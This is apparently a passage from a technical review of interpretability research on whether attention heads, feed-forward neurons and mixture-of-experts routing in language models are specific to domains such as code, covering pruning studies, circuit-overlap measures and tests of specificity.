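Feed-forward pruning is clearly more selective than attention pruning in three of the models, but the two are practically equal in Pythia. Pochinkov and Schoots point out that Pythia was the only one of these model families trained without dropout. The results led them to propose that dropout makes neurons more task-specific, although they had expected it to spread each ability over more neurons and make abilities harder to separate. This is only a hypothesis, because Pythia is a single exception and differs from the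 other models in more than dropout. If it is right, feed-forward pruning may not be more selective in other models trained without dropout either.

Pruning entire heads was less selective than pruning individual neurons in either attention heads or feed-forward blocks. This matters for importance profiles because the evidence that feed-forward layers are more specialised comes from comparing neurons in the two components. The study did not compare whole heads with whole blocks, and pruning a whole block would probably not be very selective, since it combines so many neurons.

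Pochinkov and Schoots also do not establish whether pruning removed the model's knowledge of how programs work or only made it worse at processing text that is laid out like code.

### Which layers help a model learn code

Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) found in *Procedural Pretraining* that attention layers are especially useful for code and feed-forward layers for natural language. This seems to conflict with the pruning results, where pruning feed-forward neurons usually separated code from text better than pruning attention did.

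The researchers first trained small models on procedural data, which are short sequences produced by simple algorithms, such as one that copies a list without its duplicates. They then kept the weights of the attention layers, the feed-forward layers, or both, reset the rest to random values, and trained the whole model on ordinary data.

| Ordinary training data | Layers that helped most |
|---|---|
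| Java source code without documentation | Attention |
| WikiText and C4 (natural language) | Feed-forward |
| CodeParrot (code with documentation) | Both together |
| Mathematics problems in words and symbols | Both together |

On natural language, a model that kept only the feed-forward layers needed 42% of the usual C4 text to match a model trained on C4 alone, while one that kept both the attention and feed-forward layers needed 55%. Jiang and colleagues found this intriguing because researchers usually think feed-forward layers store facts, and procedural data contain none.

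These experiments test which starting weights help a model learn, whereas pruning tests which parts a finished model uses, so their results can easily differ. For example, an attention head might learn from procedural data to find an earlier matching symbol. That would help a new model learn Java, where brackets and variable names must match, but the finished model might also use the head to match names in a novel. Pruning would then show that the head is general. Feed-forward neurons could become specific to code by learning the names of library functions, which appear only in the later training data.

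Training can also change which neurons matter. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ranked the feed-forward neurons of OLMoE, which has public training checkpoints, by importance at different stages of training. The rankings at the first and last pre-training checkpoints had a correlation of only 0.337. The layers that help a model at the start of training are therefore weak evidence of where it will process code once trained.

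### Neurons for single programming languages

Models may still have neurons for Python, even though Pochinkov had difficulty separating it from other code. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) found neurons specialised for individual programming languages in models built for programming, as well as a separate set that matters for generating code in any language. It scored each neuron by combining the strength of its activation with the gradient of the loss, so a neuron had to be both active and influential to score high. Removing neurons confirmed the specialisation, and the pattern of specialised neurons reflected how the languages are related.

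For Llama 3.1, the evidence is more mixed. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) identified language-specific neurons for most languages it examined, but not for Java or C#. It used language activation probability entropy, which measures how evenly a neuron's activity is spread over languages. If $p_{n,k}$ is the probability that neuron $n$ is active on a token of language $k$, the measure is

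$$H_n = -\sum_k q_{n,k} \log q_{n,k}, \qquad q_{n,k} = \frac{p_{n,k}}{\sum_{k'} p_{n,k'}}$$

A neuron active only on Python has an entropy of 0, one equally active on just Java and C# has an entropy of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, and one equally active on eight languages has an entropy of about 2.08. A neuron active on only two similar languages therefore appears less specialised than a neuron active on one. According to the paper, Java and C# align closely with other languages, so the model may handle them with shared neurons.

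The language-specific neurons were concentrated in the lower layers, but those exclusive to one programming language were in the top layers. This may be because the lower layers recognise features that several languages share, while the top layers have to produce the exact syntax of one language.

### How models with experts route code and text

Mixture-of-experts models divide the feed-forward block into smaller networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. A small network called a router makes the choice. If $p_e(x)$ is the weight that the router gives to expert $e$, with zero for any expert it does not choose, the block's output is

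$$y = \sum_{e} p_e(x)\, \text{FFN}_e(x)$$

Counting the router's choices is enough to tell which experts in a feed-forward block a model uses on code. If each expert handled one domain, the counts would show it.

Mostly they do not. According to *RouterInterp* (2026), an early study of the Mixtral model found that routing varied little between subsets of the Pile and followed syntax more closely than topic. *RouterInterp* repeated the test with about 10 million tokens from 16 subsets, including code, web pages, and legal and scientific text. For each expert and subset it computed

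$$\frac{p(\text{subset} \mid \text{expert})}{p(\text{subset})}$$

which is 1 when the expert receives that subset's tokens at the same rate as they occur overall. The values varied little, and most were at or slightly below 1. Some must be above 1, however, because the values for any subset average exactly 1 across the experts in a layer once each expert counts in proportion to its tokens. A few experts could therefore favour code even when the overall pattern looks flat.

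The paper's explanation is that each expert handles several unrelated, very narrow kinds of text. For example, an expert might receive closing brackets in code, case numbers in court judgments and dates on web pages. It would be highly selective, but it might still draw tokens from each subset at close to the normal rate.

*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) also describes experts as narrow, but finds that many are restricted to a domain. For example, one early expert in OLMoE deals with patent and legal citations. Broadly, the first layers join pieces of words, the middle layers handle syntax, deeper layers retrieve domain knowledge, and the last layers enforce formatting.

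The pattern of routing across experts can also identify a text's domain when no single expert does. *GigaChat Family* (2025), a report on a group of Russian-language models, counted how often each text used each expert in every layer, then grouped texts with similar counts. The texts formed clear groups for programming, sports, cooking and biology. Hundreds of small differences in expert use can together separate code from recipes, although differences in vocabulary could also produce such groups, since routing depends on the token.

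### Neurons inside the experts

Zhou and colleagues set out to reconcile these findings by looking at the neurons inside the experts. They scored each neuron by the size of what it adds to the stream, including the router's weight:

$$I_n(D) = \lVert w_n \rVert_2 \sqrt{\sum_{t \in D} \big(p_e(t)\, a_n(t)\big)^2}$$

They applied this to six models and nine groups of text, covering chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code. Each group had 128 documents, which they split in half to check how well the results repeated. Of the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer, the two halves of one domain shared 58–74%, while different domains shared 15–24%. These ranges correspond to Jaccard overlaps of about 0.41–0.59 and 0.08–0.14, compared with about 0.03 for random sets.

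The two halves of each domain agreed partly because they used the same experts. But they also agreed on which neurons mattered inside those experts, by 22 to 40 points more than the choice of experts would predict. The difference between domains largely persisted on tokens that all the domains share, so the mix of tokens probably doesn't explain most of the difference. The Llama 2-7B profiles don't include this comparison on shared tokens.

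To connect neurons with routing, Zhou and colleagues started with the neurons selected for only one domain. They called an expert enriched for a domain if it held significantly more of that domain's neurons than expected. They then checked whether the router favoured those experts on new text from the domain.

| Model | Experts enriched for a domain | Share of the domain's exclusive neurons they hold | Correlation between enrichment and routing | Extra routing share on their own domain (points) |
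|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 16% | 83% | 0.67 | 26.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 14% | 83% | 0.57 | 19.2 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 13% | 83% | 0.57 | 20.7 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 18% | 83% | 0.65 | 19.6 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 23% | 66% | 0.37 | 3.7 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 17% | 72% | 0.64 | 13.5 |

Experts thus contain neurons for several domains in different proportions, and the router tends to send a domain's tokens to the experts with more neurons for that domain. This would explain why one study finds that some experts are used more for certain domains, while another finds no clear boundaries between domains.

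The scoring method partly produces the correlations in the table, because a neuron scores higher when the router uses its expert more often. After Zhou and colleagues divided each neuron's score by the number of tokens its expert received, the link remained in every model, but the median correlations fell to 0.16–0.38.

Format also mattered, though less than content. Neurons selected on multiple-choice questions overlapped by only 35% with those selected on free text about the same subject or in the same language, compared with 61–67% between two samples in the same format. Code appeared only as text to generate, so a comparison with multiple-choice questions about medicine would reflect differences in both domain and format.

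The choice of which neurons to keep when pruning a model can greatly affect its coding ability. Zhou and colleagues removed half the neurons in Qwen3's experts. When they used text from eleven domains to choose which neurons to keep, the model scored 4.0% on MBPP and 0.6% on HumanEval. When they used only the five domains that involve generating text, it scored 66.8% and 63.4%, and still kept 80% of its performance on multiple-choice tasks. Since the five domains were not all code, some of the neurons kept only in the second case may help with writing long answers in general.

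## Testing whether a component is specific to a domain

Calling a component a code head makes a comparison, so a test of the claim needs more than one domain. It can proceed in four steps:

1. Score the components on a sample of texts from each domain, and select a set for each, such as the ten highest-scoring heads.
2. Remove each set in turn, and measure the loss of performance on new texts from every domain.
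3. Repeat the removals with many random sets that contain the same numbers of heads and feed-forward blocks, ideally in the same layers.
4. Compute the specificity gap, which is the loss on the set's own domain minus the average loss on the others.

There are two versions of the gap. Let $L_A(S_B)$ be the loss on domain $A$ after removing the set selected on domain $B$, and let $n$ be the number of domains. Then

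$$\text{domain gap}(A) = L_A(S_A) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{B \neq A} L_B(S_A)$$

$$\text{set gap}(A) = L_A(S_A) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{B \neq A} L_A(S_B)$$

The domain gap removes the same components and compares texts. The set gap uses the same texts and compares which components are missing. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Heads removed | Points lost on code | Points lost on web text |
|---|---|---|
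| Ten code heads | 30 | 8 |
| Ten web heads | 25 | 10 |
| Ten random heads (average) | 6 | 2 |

Code is easier to damage in this model, whichever heads are removed, so the code heads' domain gap of 30 − 8 = 22 points makes them look more specialised than they are. Their set gap for code is only 30 − 25 = 5 points, because removing the web heads hurts code almost as much. The web heads have a set gap of 2 points and a domain gap of −15, so the domain gap makes them look more like code heads.

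Subtracting the losses from random heads helps only a little, because the code heads still appear to favour code by 24 − 6 = 18 points. Averaged over all the domains, the two gaps are always equal (3.5 points here), because they subtract the same losses in a different order. They can differ widely for a single domain, so the whole table is worth reporting.

The set gap is also zero if removing any of the sets reduces the model to guessing, even if the sets don't overlap. Detecting a small gap requires many test questions. With 200 questions, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points.

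### Six tasks in five small models

Li and Subramani used the set gap to test circuits for six tasks: adding two-digit numbers, evaluating true-or-false expressions, the Mary and John task, finding an object's colour in a passage, and the easy and hard parts of ARC, a collection of school science questions. The colour and science tasks are multiple choice, and none of the six is a coding task. They tested Qwen3 4B and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B.

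They scored the components on 1,000 examples per task, using two attribution methods that compare each prompt with a contrasting one. The top $K$% of components on example $i$ form that example's circuit, $C_i$. The task's circuit, $S_P$, contains every component that appears in at least a share $P$ of the example circuits. To measure consistency, they calculated how much of an average example's circuit the task circuit covers:

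$$\text{Reuse}@P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{|S_P \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

They then set each task's circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples of every task. They repeated the procedure with individual feed-forward neurons in place of heads and blocks. The table gives the results for $K = 10\%$ and $P = 50\%$. The fourth column shows how much more accuracy the model lost than it did when they removed a random set, as a share of its original accuracy.

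| Units | Scoring method | Median reuse | Loss beyond random set | Gap with zeros (points) | Gap with averages (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and blocks | Integrated gradients | 88.6% | 56% | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and blocks | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 11% | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons | Integrated gradients | 3.9% | 49% | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons | Relevance patching | 4.5% | 50% | 26.8 | 30.7 |

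Circuits of attention heads and feed-forward blocks recur from one example to the next but are hardly specific to their task. Neuron circuits are much more specific, but those neurons that recur in at least half of a task's examples make up only about 4% of the neurons a typical example uses. Replacing outputs with their averages instead of zeros does not change this contrast.

The average gap of 5.4 points for relevance patching comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, whose gaps are 13.1 and 13.7 points. The gaps for the other three models range from −1.0 to 1.1 points. Among the neuron results, the Mary and John task is an exception, because removing its circuit did not lower accuracy at all. The true-or-false task had little room to show a gap, because four of the five models started at only 57–72% accuracy and guessing gives about 50%.

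### How much of each model the test removes

The circuits of heads and blocks contain a large share of each model's feed-forward blocks, which may explain the small gaps. With integrated gradients, 17 components appear in all six task circuits of the base Llama 3.2 3B, and 14 of them are feed-forward blocks, half of the model's 28. Removing any one circuit therefore removes at least half of the blocks, and removing the addition circuit removes all 28. In the Gemma models, feed-forward blocks make up 93.5% and 98.5% of the circuits.

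A model that has lost most of its feed-forward blocks will probably fail at almost anything. If so, the gap of 0.7 points shows that all six tasks need these blocks, but shows little about whether the attention heads in the circuits are specific. The random control has a related problem, because Li and Subramani drew the same numbers of heads and blocks from outside the circuit, and a circuit that contains all 28 blocks leaves none to draw.

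The three shared heads in Llama 3.2 3B seem to have general roles. One gives about 76% of its attention to the beginning-of-text token. Another, L15H18, attends mostly to the body of the prompt, focusing on the tokens the task requires. It gives 34% of its attention to the digits in addition problems and 47% to the names in the Mary and John task. A researcher who saw only the addition prompts could easily mistake it for a head specific to numbers.

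To look for task-specific components, Li and Subramani split each pair of circuits into a shared part and the parts unique to each task. This time they counted only components that appeared in every example. For most tasks, removing the unique part harmed performance on other tasks about as much as on the task it came from, or more.

Addition was the exception. Removing the components unique to its circuit cut accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks. The circuit was still specific to addition in most models when only the top 1% of components were kept, which left it with between two and eleven. Addition may depend on components that the other tasks don't need, or it may need more of the feed-forward blocks.

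The neuron results are consistent with a broader study, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested 2,070 pairs of tasks in six models. For each pair, the study selected the top 0.1% of neurons for one task, replaced their activations with those from an alternative input, and measured performance on the other task. Replacing the activations of neurons selected on language tasks lowered performance by 20.4% on other language tasks and by less than 0.5% on tasks from other domains. Language was the most selective domain, so these figures are not typical.

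### Two methods, one task

The choice of attribution method changed the circuits more than the choice of task did. Circuits found for the same task by integrated gradients and relevance patching had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.23, while circuits found for two different tasks by integrated gradients alone had an average overlap of 0.56. An overlap of 0.23 is well above the 0.05 expected from random sets of this size, but it is low for two circuits that are supposed to describe the same task.

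The two methods differ partly in how many feed-forward blocks they include. In Gemma 2 2B, integrated gradients selected circuits in which at least 83% of the components were feed-forward blocks. With relevance patching, the share was between 19% and 61%, depending on the task. Relevance patching also computes its coefficients only on the contrasting prompt, rather than along the path between the two prompts.

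Li and Subramani reached the same overall conclusion with both methods, so it does not depend on either list being right. A claim about a particular head is less certain. If the head appears in the code circuit under only one method, its apparent specificity may result from how it was scored.

Relevance patching also grouped tasks by format. The colour task and the science questions have little content in common, but their circuits overlapped by 0.46–0.86. The contrasting prompts for these tasks differed only in the order of the answers, so the circuits probably contain many components that find the letter of the right answer. A comparison between code and science questions could also pick up differences in format.

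### Why compressed sensing found specific heads

Bair and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion, since removing five heads greatly reduced performance on mathematics or code but barely affected general benchmarks. The two studies differ in at least six ways, and the evidence rules out only some of these differences as explanations for the opposing conclusions.

Model size can't be the whole explanation, because both studies tested the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B. The choice of replacement for removed outputs is also an unlikely cause, because both studies used zeros and got similar results with averages.

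The most plausible explanation is that Bair and colleagues scored only attention heads, so their lists could not include the feed-forward blocks that make up most of the components shared by the other study's circuits. Neither study tested this directly. Testing it would require selecting only heads with the attribution methods, or adding feed-forward blocks to the compressed sensing search.

The number of components probably matters too. Five heads are less than 1% of the heads in Llama 3.2 3B, whereas a circuit from the top 10% has dozens of components. Li and Subramani's smaller circuits partly test this, and at 1% only the addition circuit was clearly specific. The 1% circuits still consisted mainly of feed-forward blocks with integrated gradients, but with relevance patching, most of them apart from addition's consisted mainly of attention heads. A small set of heads is therefore not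 automatically specific.

Bair and colleagues also filtered out universal heads, because including them would have made the sets less specific. Their results from removing single heads support this part of the explanation. But filtering may not be enough. Li and Subramani's components that were unique to one task's circuit had also passed a kind of filter, yet they were specific only on addition.

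The studies also measured different things. Bair and colleagues selected heads by their effect on benchmark accuracy, then compared the drop in accuracy on the target benchmark with the drop on general ones. This difference, a domain gap, can be large because the target benchmark is easily disrupted. Writing out a solution to a mathematics problem takes many steps, and one mistake can spoil the answer, while a multiple-choice question needs only one choice. Disabling random heads also reduced accuracy more on GSM8K than on MBPP, but the reduction was far too small to account for the main result.

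The choice of tasks may partly explain the conflict. Both studies found components specific to arithmetic but had trouble finding any specific to multiple-choice questions about knowledge. When Bair and colleagues searched Llama 3.1 8B for heads specific to hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, the sets overlapped, and no search method produced a large drop. This pattern suggests that some abilities have specific heads and others do not, but it comes from comparing two studies that used different methods and cannot be compared on code.

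An experiment on Llama 3.2 3B could settle much of this. Researchers would select five heads for each task with each kind of method, then remove each set and test the model on code, mathematics, science questions and ordinary text. Repeating the experiment with five feed-forward blocks would show whether the type of component explains the difference.

### Retrieval heads transfer between tasks

Retrieval heads, which copy information from earlier in a long text, are a useful test case because searching for them with almost any document task will find some. In *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks*, Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues wrote eight tasks that each require extracting a different fact from a company's annual report. In three models with 7–8 billion parameters, they ranked the heads separately for each task, removed the top heads for one task, and measured accuracy on all eight. Within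 each model, accuracy fell broadly across the tasks.

They also tested whether the pattern held across models. How destructive a task's heads were in one model explained only 2–15% of the variation in another, but how much each task suffered was more consistent, with 18–59% explained. Some tasks are therefore easier to damage than others across models, which is the weakness of the domain gap in the invented example.

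Heads found using images can also be the ones that retrieve from written text. *From Retrieval to Recognition* (2026) identified heads that transcribe text from pictures and, separately, heads that retrieve or copy from written text. In Qwen3-VL, a model that reads both, 74.1–84.6% of the transcription heads were also in the retrieval set, which had only 30 heads. Most of the transcription heads in this model are therefore not specific to reading images, even though an image task was used to find them.

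What a model retrieves may affect which heads it uses more than the medium does. *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (2026) reports that retrieving a string of digits engages largely the same heads whether the digits are spoken in a recording or shown in a video, while a different kind of target engages a partly different set. The removal test compares removing each set with removing an equal number of random heads from the same layers, on examples not used to select the heads. It also gives a 95% interval for the additional damage from removing the selected heads, so readers can tell whether the difference is larger than the uncertainty.

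Some attention-head functions transfer between datasets better than others. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) distinguishes heads that help a model recognise the possible labels from heads that help it learn which text gets which label. In three Llama models, removing the top 3% of recognition heads found on film reviews cut accuracy to nearly zero on three other datasets. The effect was weaker on two more datasets and in the Qwen models. The learning heads varied substantially between datasets, so averaging over both kinds of head would hide the difference.

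### When the same head changes its role

A head can be important for two domains and do something different in each. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, tested this by changing only the instruction. Their prompts stated whether A was connected to B, B to C, and A to C. One instruction asked whether A was connected to C through B, and another asked whether A was connected to C directly.

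They nudged the output of an earlier head and measured how later heads responded. In a Falcon model with 1.5 billion parameters, changing the instruction more than doubled the effect of one head on another, from 0.0107 to 0.0238 in their standardised units. The first head's effect on a third head changed from negative to slightly positive. The facts in the prompt stayed the same, so they cannot explain the change.

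In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 14B, they also switched the task without changing the prompt. They took the average difference between the activations for "read fact 1" and "read fact 2" and added it to the residual stream in an early layer. Each model then gave the answer for the other fact on all 512 prompts where the two facts required opposite answers. The heads they tracked also switched to the other fact. In Gemma, the share of one later head's response that depended on the second fact rose by 97.1 percentage points.

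Although that head tracked the new task almost perfectly, restoring its original output recovered only 1.6% of the change in the model's preference between the two answers, so the answer hardly depended on that head alone.

Equal scores on code and web text in a head's domain profile therefore do not show that the head does the same thing in both. It might match variable names in one and people's names in the other, or pass its output to different later components. The experiment used short artificial prompts and a few selected heads, so it shows that such changes happen but not how common they are between ordinary domains.

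*From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) also reports shared components with different effects. Separate searches for kinds of relation between words, such as part and whole, found 79 of the 80 heads that a general search had found. But interventions transferred best to the same narrow kind of relation and had a slightly negative effect on relations from other families. So two lists of heads can be nearly identical even though the best way to change the heads' outputs differs.

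### General and specialist models

If domains had their own components, training a model further on one domain might change which components matter. In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, Keng and Sun (2026) compared the general instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B with UltraMedical, a version trained further on medical text. The two tasks were to choose the definition of a medical term from five options and to decide whether a word in a patient's record was jargon.

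UltraMedical scored lower than the general model on both tasks, with 74.1% against 76.1% on definitions and 53.1% against 58.8% on spotting jargon. The confidence intervals overlap on definitions but not on jargon.

Keng and Sun scored each head and feed-forward block by how often its direct contribution to the output favoured the right answer. The two models' rankings largely agreed, with a weighted Kendall's $\tau$, which gives more weight to the top of the ranking, of 0.72 on definitions and 0.59 on jargon. Removing the 20 highest-scoring components for definitions reduced either model's accuracy to chance, and removing the components selected in one model from the other had a similar effect.

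The further training therefore seems to have changed how strongly existing components contribute, rather than moving the ability to new ones. However, the scores leave out effects that pass through later layers, so a reorganisation there could go unnoticed. The evidence also comes from only one specialist model, which was not clearly better at the specialist tasks.

On the task of spotting jargon, removing the components selected by the ranking hurt performance little more than removing random ones, so the ranking did not identify components that the task particularly needed.

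To find out whether any components handled jargon in general, Keng and Sun added a materials science version of the task and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about ordinary passages. Nine components of the general model were in the top 50 for both kinds of jargon but not for BoolQ. If the rankings were unrelated, about two would be expected by chance.

The best candidate for a jargon-specific component, L20H10, answered 76.9% of the materials questions and 56.2% of the medical ones correctly, but only 50.5% of BoolQ. Whether some other components qualify depends more on the cutoff. L18H26, for example, scored 55.3% on medical jargon and 53.9% on BoolQ, a difference of only 1.4 points. These results don't support calling the nine components medical, and showing that they are specific to jargon would require a removal test.

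A component's contribution can also differ between two tasks in the same domain, so a single score for the domain may average a helpful contribution with a harmful one. Head L30H27 was among the best at choosing medical definitions, but it pushed UltraMedical towards labelling ordinary words, such as "tablet", as jargon. When Keng and Sun learned new weights for the components' contributions, this head's weight fell to about zero, and accuracy on spotting jargon rose by three points.

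### Signs that a specificity claim has failed

A claim that a component or set is specific to a domain is in trouble if:

- random sets with the same numbers of heads and blocks in the same layers do similar damage
- components selected on another domain harm this one just as much
- the harm spreads to domains that were missing from the original comparison
- a separate search on an unrelated domain returns mostly the same components
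- the effect disappears on a second dataset from the same domain, or when free text replaces multiple choice
- the gap depends on counting lost points instead of the share of the original score
- the gap vanishes when averages replace zeros, or when the comparison includes only tokens that both domains share
- the model repeats itself or produces unreadable answers, which suggests a general breakdown
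- every set reduces accuracy to guessing, so that no gap could appear. In this case the test has failed, and smaller sets may still show a difference.
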